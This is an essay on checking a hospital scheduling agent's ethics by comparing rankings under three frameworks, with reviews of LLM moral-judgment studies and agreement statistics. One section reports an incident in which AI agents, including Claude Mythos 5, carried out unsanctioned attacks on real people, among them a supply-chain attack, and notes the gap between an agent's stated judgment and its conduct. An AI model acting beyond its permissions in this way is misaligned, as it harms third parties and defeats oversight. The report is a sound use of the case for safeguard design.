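Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models in several wordings. When the prompt named the problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14 percent of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the scenario in full, GPT-4o answered yes every time. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99 percent of the time. Someone who tried only the first wording might have concluded that GPT-4o was reluctant to sacrifice one person for five.

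GPT-4o-mini answered yes to the footbridge case 7 percent of the time when the question used "should" and 92 percent of the time when it used "permissible". A theory can permit an act without recommending it, so some change would be reasonable. But the same model kept answering yes to the trolley problem after Himmelreich reversed what yes and no meant, so its yes answers are poor evidence of a moral view. Asking a model to rank described options avoids both problems, although it could still favor whichever option is labeled A.

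Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured such effects on 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers then changed the text or the instructions while trying to keep the dispute the same.

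| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (disputes where three identical runs differed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue meant to persuade, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| The explanation came before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions to judge at all | 55.0% |

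Trivial edits made no more difference than running the same prompt again, but retelling the story in another voice made a much larger difference. The result for retelling is the least certain, because another model had to convert free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same conversion agreed only 66 percent of the time.

Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal how sensitive a model is to its wording. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models across repeated runs, giving the same verdict all three times for 96 percent of the disputes. But moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39 percent of its verdicts.

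These experiments asked for the models' own judgments, so their figures don't show how steady framework rankings are. Those rankings may be steadier, because a detailed definition of a theory leaves less room for interpretation. A sensible precaution is to write every case in the third person from one template, with the instructions always in the same place. If the scheduling agent describes its own cases, "I found an error in the bookings" could produce a different ranking from "The agent found an error in the bookings".

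Repeated runs are still useful because random variation causes unnecessary flags. Suppose all three frameworks favor B, but any single run has a 5 percent chance of putting another option first. With one run per framework, at least one analysis will pick another option in 1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent of cases. If each framework is run three times and the majority counts, the chance that at least two of its runs miss B is 0.7 percent, and the chance of an unnecessary flag across the three frameworks drops to about 2 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't apply to a model that consistently misreads Scanlon and makes the same mistake in all three runs.

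Repeated runs can also help identify close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the disputes on which a model's verdict varied between identical runs were also the ones where it was most likely to change after an edit. An unstable ranking may therefore need human review even when the frameworks' majority answers match. The program should record this instability separately, because a framework analysis that gives different answers across runs is different from two frameworks that disagree.

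Results can also change over time. Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. The models in his study are old, but any hospital that rents a model from a provider faces the same risk. It should therefore rerun its test cases regularly and record the system version that the provider reports with each answer.

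### Whether the analysis stays within its framework

Models mix ethical theories when they aren't told which one to use. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* had three models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the step relied on each. The top-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 percent of the time, and only 16 to 18 percent of responses kept the same one throughout.

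A small difference in emphasis or a small scoring error could have caused those switches, because the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points. The prompt also influenced the scores. All three models leaned most towards utilitarianism at the third step, which told them to look at the situation "from multiple perspectives". The researchers chose that phrase to avoid favoring a theory, but they acknowledge that it may lead models to weigh benefits against drawbacks. A framework prompt shouldn't include a general step like this, because it could add utilitarian reasoning to all three analyses.

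Models drift much less when a prompt assigns them a theory. The team told the same three models to use only one theory on 90 scenarios and scored the results in the same way:

| Assigned theory | Average points for that theory | Steps in which it led |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 76.5 | 95.8% |
| Kantian deontology | 60.5 | 97.5% |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 62.5 | 97.3% |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 49.2 | 82.7% |
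| Gauthier's contractarianism | 53.0 | 81.4% |

When GPT-5 had to reason from Scanlon's contractualism, the scorer gave its reasoning an average of 20.9 points for that theory and 20.6 for utilitarianism. Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning leaked into other theories about as much, and Llama-3.3-70B's about half as much. Contractualism, one of the three frameworks in the agreement check, scored lowest of all the theories when it was the assigned one. Every model in *MoReBench* also did worst or nearly worst on it.

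Some of this leakage may not be real. A good contractualist analysis of the hospital case has to discuss the sicker patient's pain, because the pain is what the patient is complaining about, and a scorer could easily count that discussion as utilitarian. The model has left contractualism only if it adds up different people's complaints. A contractarian analysis has slipped into Scanlon's theory if it counts objections from the future victims of the leaking power plant.

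The same project shows why the definitions matter. In a pilot study, the researchers gave the scoring model a one-line description of contractualism as a theory that emphasizes relationships, empathy and protecting vulnerable people, which they acknowledge is closer to the ethics of care. Under that definition, contractualism was the most common theory in the models' final steps, at 35.5 percent. With fuller definitions and a partly different set of models, only 28 of the 621 responses that kept one leading theory were contractualist. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much the definition mattered. Still, a designer who used the one-line version would be checking for agreement with the wrong theory.

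### Why accuracy on commonsense labels doesn't measure fidelity

The researchers also tested whether keeping to one theory makes models more accurate. Six OpenAI models answered 100 scenarios, with or without a step-by-step structure. The models either chose their own theories or had to use an assigned one. When assigned a theory, each model answered every scenario five times, once under each of five theories, and the researchers averaged the results.

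| | Free choice of theories | One theory at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The models followed the instruction to use one theory in about 96 percent of responses, so failure to follow it doesn't explain the lower accuracy. The researchers conclude that models reason best when they combine several theories in an organized way. That would be discouraging for an agreement check, which depends on keeping the theories apart.

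But "accurate" here means matching a label from one of three benchmarks of everyday morality, including ETHICS. Those labels record the judgments of ordinary people, who also mix theories. In the hospital case, most people would presumably call the lie wrong. A consequentialist analysis that correctly ranked the lie first would then be scored as a mistake, and the model would have to abandon consequentialism and condemn the lie to be scored as accurate.

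Averaging over five theories makes this worse. Suppose three of them imply that an act is acceptable and two imply that it isn't. A model that applied all five perfectly would match a yes-or-no label 60 or 40 percent of the time, depending on the label. It could reach 100 percent only by misapplying some of the theories. The drop from 60.8 to 53.4 percent could therefore come from poor reasoning or from faithful reasoning under theories that disagree with common opinion.

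The labels have other weaknesses. In the ETHICS sample for the project's main experiment, all the utilitarian items had the same correct answer, so a model could score 100 percent by giving that answer every time. A model could also score 88 percent on the virtue items by always answering that the character trait did not apply, but the three models scored between 24 and 40 percent. To measure fidelity, the designer needs rankings from people who know the theory, like the nine experts' rankings described in the previous section.

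### Whether the reasons produce the answer

An analysis can stay within its framework and still only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs of this by giving 100 scenarios to five models with their reasoning mode off and then on. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose a label for the framework it had used. Turning on reasoning changed the label in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios but the verdict in only 1 to 9 percent.

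| Model | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

This pattern suggests that models attach labels to verdicts that are already fixed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There were six labels and only two verdicts, so labels had more ways to change. Two theories can also support the same verdict, in which case changing the label is harmless. Even when the mode stayed the same, labels differed between repeated runs in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and verdicts in 0 to 7, so much of the difference may be noise. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the framework, which encourages models to pick a label to fit a verdict they have already given.

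Claude also used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so Madur's experiment hardly tests what reasoning does in Claude. An agreement check avoids some of these problems by assigning the framework instead of asking the model to name one afterwards. A ranking that stays the same under every assigned framework, even where the theories conflict, is much better evidence that the model's verdict is fixed.

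In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley problems about whom a self-driving car should save, and asked for reasons either before or after the decision. A judge model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving the most lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally.

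Averaged over all the models, about 53 percent of the reasons given before a decision were consequentialist, compared with 62 percent of those given after it. Samway and colleagues describe the later reasons as mainly consequentialist and the earlier ones as mainly deontological, but these averages show that the claim about the earlier reasons is too strong. Those reasons were mostly deontological only in some kinds of case, such as choices between men and women.

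The decisions changed as well. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger one, models averaged 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. So when models decided first, they gave more consequentialist reasons but made less consequentialist decisions. The reasons a model gave before deciding also predicted its decisions better than those it gave afterwards. This is only a correlation, but it fits the *MoReBench* experiment, in which replacing a model's written reasoning usually changed its choice. Together, these results are a good reason to ask for the analysis before the decision.

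*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems, some of them deliberately absurd. The researchers told the models to act as ethics experts guided by one of several philosophies, and to give their answer before explaining it. They looked for explanations that argued against the model's own answer. These mismatches were most common under deontology, at 14 percent, compared with 5 percent under utilitarianism and 8 percent when the prompt named no philosophy.

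According to Ding and colleagues, the deontological explanations often stated a rule against harming innocent people, but the answers switched to saving the greater number when the stakes were high. The instruction to use deontology had little effect on the answers overall. Models pulled the lever 63 percent of the time under deontology and 66 percent with no philosophy specified, while utilitarianism raised the figure to 82 percent. Some of the lever pulls under deontology may be faithful to it, because many deontologists would divert the original trolley. But a hospital that relied on the explanations to check its deontological analysis would sometimes be reading an argument for the opposite of the model's ranking. A person or a second model should compare each analysis with its final ranking and discard the run if they conflict.

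Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found a related mismatch between arguments and choices in some of the 13 models they tested. They classified responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Judge models put 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, and the stage barely varied with the dilemma. Asking a model to respond as a moral philosopher didn't significantly change the stage either. A few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage arguments but made choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

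Kohlberg's stages are a poor measure of fidelity to an ethical framework. Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists all argue from general principles, so faithful analyses under all three theories could be scored at the top stages. It is also unclear how an action on its own can belong to a stage, since people can do the same thing for selfish or principled reasons. The study is better evidence that a model can easily produce elevated moral language, and that a reader shouldn't take such language as a sign of careful reasoning.

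### Steadier rankings are not necessarily better

A designer could train a model, or adjust its prompt, until its rankings no longer depended on the order of the options. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind got roughly this result while training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well. They trained it on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each paired with five ethical frameworks. For each dilemma and framework, the model wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it judged better argued.

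| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the options changed the verdict | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| The model sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The model accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| The model chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The second row measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by counting disputes in which the model agreed with the narrator whichever side the narrator took. Training more than halved the effect of order but barely changed sycophancy, and the model became slightly worse at understanding fables. The team trained only one small model, and only once in each configuration, so larger models may respond differently. Still, this example shows that a model can become more consistent without judging any better.

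The model's style also became more emphatic, but not more distinctively Kantian. It used "must" and "should" much more often under all five frameworks, while its use of Kantian vocabulary under Kantian prompts fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

Prompting can have the same effect without training. When the team put four selected examples of direct answers in the prompt, reversing the options changed only 2.1 percent of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts. Worked examples are a common way to improve a prompt, so a designer who adds them should measure fidelity again.

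### Changing the case to test the framework

The simplest way for a model to pass a consistency test without applying the frameworks is to rank the honest option first every time. Order, wording and repetition would not affect its rankings, and the three frameworks would always agree. The model fails if the designer changes a fact that *should* alter the ranking under one framework but not under another.

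We can make several such changes to the hospital case. As before, suppose moving the slot brings a net relief of 10 units, the truth does 2 units of harm to the other patient, the false story does 1 unit of harm, and reporting the error is worth 3.

| Change to the facts | Consequentialism | Deontology | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | B |
| The lie has a 10 percent chance of discovery, which would cost 50 units of trust | B | B | B |
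| Moving the slot also causes 500 people a trivial delay, worth 12 units in total | D | B | B |
| The hospital had promised the less sick patient that the booking would stand | C | D | B or D |

In the second row, the expected harm from discovery is 5 units, which reduces the value of the lie from 9 to 4, so B ranks first with 8. In the third row, the small delays turn both reassignments into a net loss, so D becomes the best option for a consequentialist. A contractualist still favors B because nobody in the crowd has a complaint as serious as several days of pain. If the model's contractualist analysis also ranks D first, the model is probably adding up complaints. The promise in the last row changes the deontological ranking, provided the specification gives promises more weight than the rule of medical need. The promise makes no difference to a hedonistic consequentialist if breaking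 it causes no additional distress.

This test needs an expert to check the predictions, but no new set of cases. It also separates two kinds of failure. If the analysis never changes, the model may be fitting it to a fixed verdict, and if it changes in every row, the model may be responding to whatever is new in the description.

The designer can also test whether the stated decisive consideration determined the ranking. If the sicker patient's pain is given as the decisive consideration in the contractualist analysis, the designer can remove the pain from the facts and run the analysis again. B should then lose first place. If it doesn't, the stated reason may not have been the real one. This result isn't conclusive, because an option can have two good reasons behind it, each sufficient on its own. The deontological case for B, for example, rests on both honesty and the rule of medical need.

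### When the stated judgment doesn't govern conduct

Even if an analysis is faithful, the agent that wrote it may act differently. Agents can stray far from what they are allowed to do, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on July 28, 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test and discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations without permission. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off some of their safety filters.

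In an October 2026 follow-up post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). An agent that does this might still write, if asked in a separate conversation, that such an attack would be harmful.

The test conditions were deliberately permissive, and a scheduling agent has far fewer opportunities to do damage. But the possibility of such a gap between judgment and conduct matters for any procedure that asks for moral analyses in separate conversations. What a model writes about an option when asked doesn't establish what it will do halfway through a long task, when it has a goal and the tools to pursue it.

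In the safest design, a separate program, not the agent, has permission to change bookings and send messages, and it carries out only the actions that belong to the accepted option. If the hospital accepts B, the program moves the slot and sends the other patient a truthful message that staff have approved. An agent that could write its own message might pass the check with B and then tell the patient that a system fault was to blame, which is option C.

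## Scoring agreement between rankings

A program can compare the frameworks' rankings in several ways, and these sometimes give opposite answers about the same case. In the hospital case, the options rank C, B, D, A under consequentialism; B, D, A, C under deontology; and B, D, C, A under contractualism. Option C is the reassignment with a lie.

### Four ways to compare the rankings

The simplest test looks only at first choices. Here they are C, B and B, so the test flags the case.

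Kendall's tau measures agreement between two complete rankings. It is the number of pairs of options that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. Four options form six pairs, and the table shows which option each framework ranks higher in each pair.

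| Pair | Consequentialism | Deontology | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B |
| A and D | D | D | D |
| B and D | B | B | B |
| A and C | C | A | C |
| B and C | C | B | B |
| C and D | C | D | D |

- Consequentialism and deontology match on three pairs and differ on three, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.
- Consequentialism and contractualism match on four and differ on two, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.
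- Deontology and contractualism match on five and differ on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

The mean is 0.33. A builder who required a mean of at least 0.5 would flag the case, and one who required 0.3 would let it through.

Kendall's W measures agreement among all the rankings at once. The program adds up the places each option received, counting 1 for first and 4 for last. The sums are 11 for A, 4 for B, 8 for C and 7 for D, with a mean of 7.5. The sums would be 3, 6, 9 and 12 if the frameworks agreed completely, and closer together with less agreement, until they were all equal if the preferences cancelled out. ProofWiki's *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance* gives the formula as W = 12S / (m²n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, m is the number of rankings and n is the number of options. Here S is 12.25 + 12.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 25, so W is (12 × 25)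 / (9 × 4 × 15) = 0.56.

W runs from 0 to 1, and three random rankings average 0.33. The hospital's score of 0.56 is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and about one in five sets of random rankings would score at least as high. A builder who read 0.56 as "more than half agreed" might let the case through by mistake.

The last method is to list the pairs on which all three frameworks agree. In the table, these are B over D, D over A and B over A. Every disputed pair includes C. A builder using this list could flag the case but ask the manager only about the lie.

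### Why the list is more useful than a score

With three complete rankings, the mean tau depends only on *how many* pairs are unanimous. A unanimous pair adds three matches, and a split pair adds one match and two mismatches. If u of the six pairs are unanimous, the mean tau is (4u − 6) / 18. It makes no difference which pairs they are, although that is what a reviewer most needs to know. Two invented cases show the problem:

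| Case | Rankings | Mean tau | W | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | CBDA, BDAC, BDCA | 0.33 | 0.56 | B over D, D over A, B over A |
| Shared favorite | BDCA, BCAD, BADC | 0.33 | 0.60 | B over A, B over C, B over D |
| Close contest | BCDA, CBDA, CBDA | 0.78 | 0.91 | All except B and C |

The hospital case and the shared favorite case have the same mean tau and the same number of unanimous pairs. But in the shared favorite case, all three frameworks rank B first and differ only over options the agent won't use. The close contest has by far the best scores, yet its frameworks disagree about what to do.

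The economist Amartya Sen argues that a list of shared comparisons can be enough to act on. His *Reason and Justice* (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. In the hospital case, B and C are both maximal, because no option beats either of them in all three rankings, but neither is optimal. Sen thinks a reasonable person may choose any maximal option. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better, although either would have been a sensible choice.

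On this view, the agent could choose B or C without asking anyone. That seems too permissive when a manager is available, but Sen's donkey is still a useful warning about delay. If the manager doesn't respond to the agent's flag before the holiday, the booking stands and the staff know about the error. This is roughly option D, which all three frameworks rank below B.

### How much agreement chance produces

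If three frameworks each ranked four options at random, they would all share a first choice 4 × (1/4)³ = 6.25 percent of the time. If a coin toss decided each framework's answer to a yes-or-no question, all three would agree 2 × (1/2)³ = 25 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore four times as likely on a yes-or-no question, which is another reason to give the model a full list of options.

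Partial agreement is even more likely to arise by chance, since exactly two of three random rankings share a first choice 56 percent of the time. The hospital's pattern of C, B, B is therefore the most common kind of result for random rankings, and a rule that accepted any two-to-one majority would accept most of them. Three random rankings also have a 25 percent chance of ordering any given pair of options the same way, so they would agree on an average of 1.5 of the six pairs, compared with three for the hospital's frameworks.

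Coin tosses set too low a baseline for agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. If three frameworks each independently approve 90 percent of an agent's proposals at random, they will all give the same answer 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73 percent of the time. A hospital whose agent mostly makes harmless proposals should therefore expect a high agreement rate even from useless analyses.

### Scoring a whole test set

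Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement across many cases. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one of the paper's examples, two people called Meg and Owen each answer 0 or 1 for ten items. They match on six items and differ on the other 40 percent. Because 14 of their 20 answers are 0, two answers drawn at random would differ only 44.2 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400 / 0.442 = 0.095, which is only slightly better than chance.

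In an agreement check, each framework takes the place of a person. The frameworks have to answer a question that means the same thing in every case, such as "May the agent do what it proposes?" First choices labeled A to D won't work, because A is a different action in each case.

An average over the whole set can hide disagreement in the cases that matter. Suppose three frameworks are unanimous in 90 of 100 cases and split two to one in the ten hard ones. If half of all the answers are yes, alpha is 0.87, above the 0.8 that social scientists usually want. If 90 percent of the answers are yes, the same number of splits gives an alpha of only 0.63, because chance alone would produce more agreement.

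Madur found a similar contrast using five language models as the raters. Alpha was 0.78 over all 100 moral scenarios but 0.08 on the 21 where the models' verdicts differed. Madur chose those 21 scenarios because the models disagreed, and with at least one dissenter among five models every time, alpha could hardly have exceeded 0.2. The low figure is therefore not evidence that the models were guessing at random. The average level of agreement implies that in about 15 of the 21 scenarios, four models agreed and only one dissented.

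Turning on the models' reasoning mode left the overall alpha almost unchanged at 0.79. Agreement improved in ten of the disputed scenarios and worsened in four, and four previously unanimous scenarios now had one dissenting ranking. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since scenarios chosen for their disagreement in one run tend to show less disagreement in the next.

It is better to sort cases before seeing any results, for example by using the four groups in the fifty-case test set. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a paper on how models allocate scarce organs, supports keeping clear and contested cases apart. It reports that models can look aligned with people in unambiguous cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

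A high alpha can be a bad sign in this kind of check. Ethical frameworks are supposed to disagree in the known-conflict cases, so a high alpha there means that the analyses don't represent the frameworks faithfully. When people sort newspaper articles into categories, by contrast, disagreement usually means that somebody made a mistake.

Chance-corrected scores from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the best models matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of labels, with a kappa of about 0.85. The annotators matched one another on 88 percent, but their kappa was only 0.755. Those figures imply that chance would produce 22 percent agreement in the first comparison and 51 percent in the second, so the models' higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean they were more reliable than the annotators.

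### Ties and silence

A deontologist might say only that C is forbidden and the other three options are permitted, which puts A, B and D in a three-way tie. A contractualist ranking of B, D, A, C wouldn't contradict this. But the tied pairs don't count as matches, so tau is only 3/6 = 0.5. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties and still gives 0.71. A program that counts contradictions would correctly report none.

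Permitted options aren't always tied, though. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest that if a theory gives more reason to choose one permissible option than another, it should rank that option higher. The program should therefore store permission and rank separately. Designers should also be suspicious if a model never reports a tie, because earlier research cited in *Who Gets the Kidney?* found models more decisive than people in moral dilemmas.

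Two options are tied if they are equally good according to a theory, and unranked if the theory doesn't determine how they compare. To tell these cases apart, the designer can make one option slightly better, perhaps by offering the less sick patient a free taxi to the new appointment. This should break a tie, but it may leave unranked options unranked.

Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or thought could fill it, and assertive if it remains after all the reasoning is done. In his example, someone can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, and may reasonably conclude that neither choice ranks above the other. If a doctor's estimate would settle the order, the program should ask for it. But when the theory doesn't rank the options, asking the model again will only make it more likely to produce a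 ranking that the theory doesn't support.

The program can handle a remaining gap by trying every way of filling it. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule of this kind for theories that leave some options unranked. Under that rule, one option beats another only if it wins under every way of filling the gaps. Suppose deontology does not rank B against D, because it is unclear whether the confirmed booking counts as a promise. The mean tau is 0.33, as before, if B is placed above D, and 0.11 if D is placed above B. The program should report this range and remove "B over D" from the list of unanimous pairs.

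Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing answers, but it leaves out any item that only one rater has answered, because there is no other answer to compare it with. If two of the three frameworks give no answer on a case, the case doesn't affect alpha, though a person should probably see it.

### A ban is more than a low rank

Deontology ranks C, the lie, last because it forbids lying to patients. Contractualism ranks A last only because the other options are better. Both options place fourth, so the rankings don't show this difference. Adding two worse lies to the list would leave C fourth out of six under deontology, and C would still be forbidden.

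Treating a ban as an enormous negative score causes a different problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. Doug has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lies. If that theory gives lying a score of minus infinity, it outweighs utilitarianism despite the 1 percent credence, and Doug must let ten people die. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting them die. Both options then score minus infinity, and the calculation can't rank one above the other. One reply they give is that a theory with absolute bans may only rank options, without measuring how much worse a lie is, in which case it can't outweigh the other theories in this way.

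A flag avoids the dilemma because the program doesn't have to weigh the ban against anything. It can store "forbidden" as a separate mark that sends the case to a person without deciding it.

The specification has to define a ban. Under act utilitarianism, every option except the best is wrong, so if "wrong" meant "forbidden", the theory would ban A, B and D in the hospital case. A workable definition is that a theory bans an option if it rules that option out however good the consequences would be.

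### Rankings that change between runs

*EvalMORAAL* (2025), an evaluation of 20 language models, asked for five answers to each question and measured how similar they were. The same method works for rankings. If a contractualist analysis puts D above C in only three runs out of five, the program shouldn't record a firm preference for D. Even four out of five is weak evidence, because a model choosing the order at random would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5 percent of the time, though it would give the same order in all five runs only 6.25 percent of the time. A cautious program could treat any pair whose order changes between runs as unranked.

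Repeated runs also show how much rankings differ when the framework stays the same. In the hospital case, the deontology and contractualism rankings have a tau of 0.67. If the rankings from two contractualist runs typically have a tau of 0.67 as well, the difference between the frameworks may be noise.

Differences between the prompts can have a similar effect, so every framework should get the same facts. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same decision with and without a description of the consequences in 73 to 97 percent of dilemmas.

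### Three rules for raising a flag

| Rule | Result in the hospital case | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first choices differ | Flag | Two nearly identical options share the votes | Every option is forbidden, but one still ranks first |
| A framework forbids the chosen option | Flag for C, but not for A, B or D | A strict theory bans a harmless white lie | The frameworks disagree, but none has a ban |
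| The mean tau is low | Depends on the threshold | The frameworks disagree only about the worst options | The frameworks disagree only about the best two |

Comparing first choices is the best starting point because it tests the decision the agent is about to make. Most false alarms come from near-ties. For example, if one framework prefers to notify the patient by phone and another by letter, the program will flag a trivial difference. Merging such options beforehand prevents most of these false alarms. The program should also repeat the comparison if the shared first choice proves impossible, since the frameworks may disagree about the second choice.

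The ban rule raises fewer flags, but it is dangerous on its own. In the hospital case, it would let the agent choose D because no framework forbids it, even though all three rank B higher. A designer can fix this by also flagging any choice that every framework ranks below some other option. Only B then passes, since A and D rank below B in every framework and deontology forbids C. The agent would give the sicker patient the slot and tell the truth without consulting the manager, overruling a consequentialist who slightly prefers the lie. That may be acceptable for appointments, but in the transmitter room case the same rule could leave Jones in pain for the sake of the viewers, because leaving him there breaks no ban.

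The correlation rule can't distinguish disagreement about the best options from disagreement about the worst, whatever threshold it uses. With three complete rankings of four options, the mean tau is 0.78 whether the frameworks disagree only about the best two or only about the worst two. The mean can take only seven values, from −0.33 to 1, and 0.78 is the highest below 1, so a threshold strict enough to catch the first case must flag every set of rankings that isn't identical. *EvalMORAAL* uses a threshold drawn from its data, flagging a conflict when two models' moral scores differ by more than 0.38. A designer could use known-conflict cases to set a similar threshold for tau, but it still couldn't separate these two situations. Correlation is more useful for monitoring. If the average rises suddenly after a model update, the designer should check whether the analyses have become less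 faithful.

For a first version, I would flag a case if the frameworks' first choices differ, if any framework forbids the chosen option, or if any framework's first choice changes between runs. The second condition adds little when the first choices match, but it catches cases where a framework forbids every option and has ranked the least bad one first.

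## Methods that combine several frameworks into one decision

Some methods settle disagreements between frameworks without consulting a person. They convert each framework's assessment of the options into scores or votes, then combine these to choose an option. They always produce a decision, which is useful when nobody is available to review a case, but the decision alone doesn't show whether it conflicts with one of the frameworks.

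### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The best-known method is the one that the firefighting robot FROBO used before adjusting its credences. It weights each theory's scores by the credence in that theory, and the option with the highest total wins. This requires more than rankings, because the scores have to show how far apart the options are. The invented scores below fit the hospital rankings. (The consequentialist figures differ slightly from the earlier ones but give the same order.)

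| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Deontology | 4 | 10 | −20 | 6 |
| Contractualism | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Average with equal credences | 1.3 | 9.3 | −2.7 | 4.7 |

B, the honest reassignment, comes first by a wide margin. C, the reassignment with a lie, comes last because its deontological score of −20 far outweighs its slight consequentialist advantage.

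If the consequentialist analysis used units a hundred times smaller, its scores would be 0, 800, 1,000 and 200. The consequentialist judgments would be the same, but C would average 327 and B 273, so the agent would tell the lie. Multiplying the original scores by any number above 19 would have the same effect.

The difficulty is comparing choiceworthiness between theories. Consequentialism implies that the gap between C and D is four times the gap between C and B, but it doesn't imply how large either gap is in a deontologist's units. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, note that philosophers have no widely accepted way to make such comparisons and still dispute whether they are possible.

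A common remedy is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average. The consequentialist scores average 5, and their squared distances from 5 are 25, 9, 25 and 9. These average 17, so the standard deviation is √17 ≈ 4.12. It is 11.75 for deontology and 3.84 for contractualism.

| After dividing | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0 | 1.94 | 2.43 | 0.49 |
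| Deontology | 0.34 | 0.85 | −1.70 | 0.51 |
| Contractualism | 0 | 2.60 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Average with equal credences | 0.11 | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

B wins again, and would still win if the consequentialist scores were multiplied by 100, because their standard deviation would grow by the same factor. But dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the ban on lying. Deontology's gap between B and C was nearly four times contractualism's (30 against 8), and is now only slightly larger (2.55 against 2.08).

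The result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds the option of using a forged test result to frighten the less sick patient into canceling, and it scores 5 under consequentialism and −200 under both deontology and contractualism. Those extreme scores increase the standard deviations for deontology and contractualism, which shrinks the gaps between their other options. C now averages 0.83 and B 0.81, so the agent chooses C and tells a lie.

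### Scoring by rank

Some theories supply only a ranking. Borda scoring handles them by giving each option one point for every option ranked below it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Deontology | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Contractualism | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

B wins, and the choice of units can't affect the result because there are no units. However, the ban on lying now counts against C no more than any other last-place ranking would.

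Borda scoring is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the list includes five slightly worse versions of the lie, each blaming something different, such as the phone line or the printer. Consequentialism ranks them all between C and B, while deontology and contractualism rank them just below C. C then beats B by 19 points to 18.

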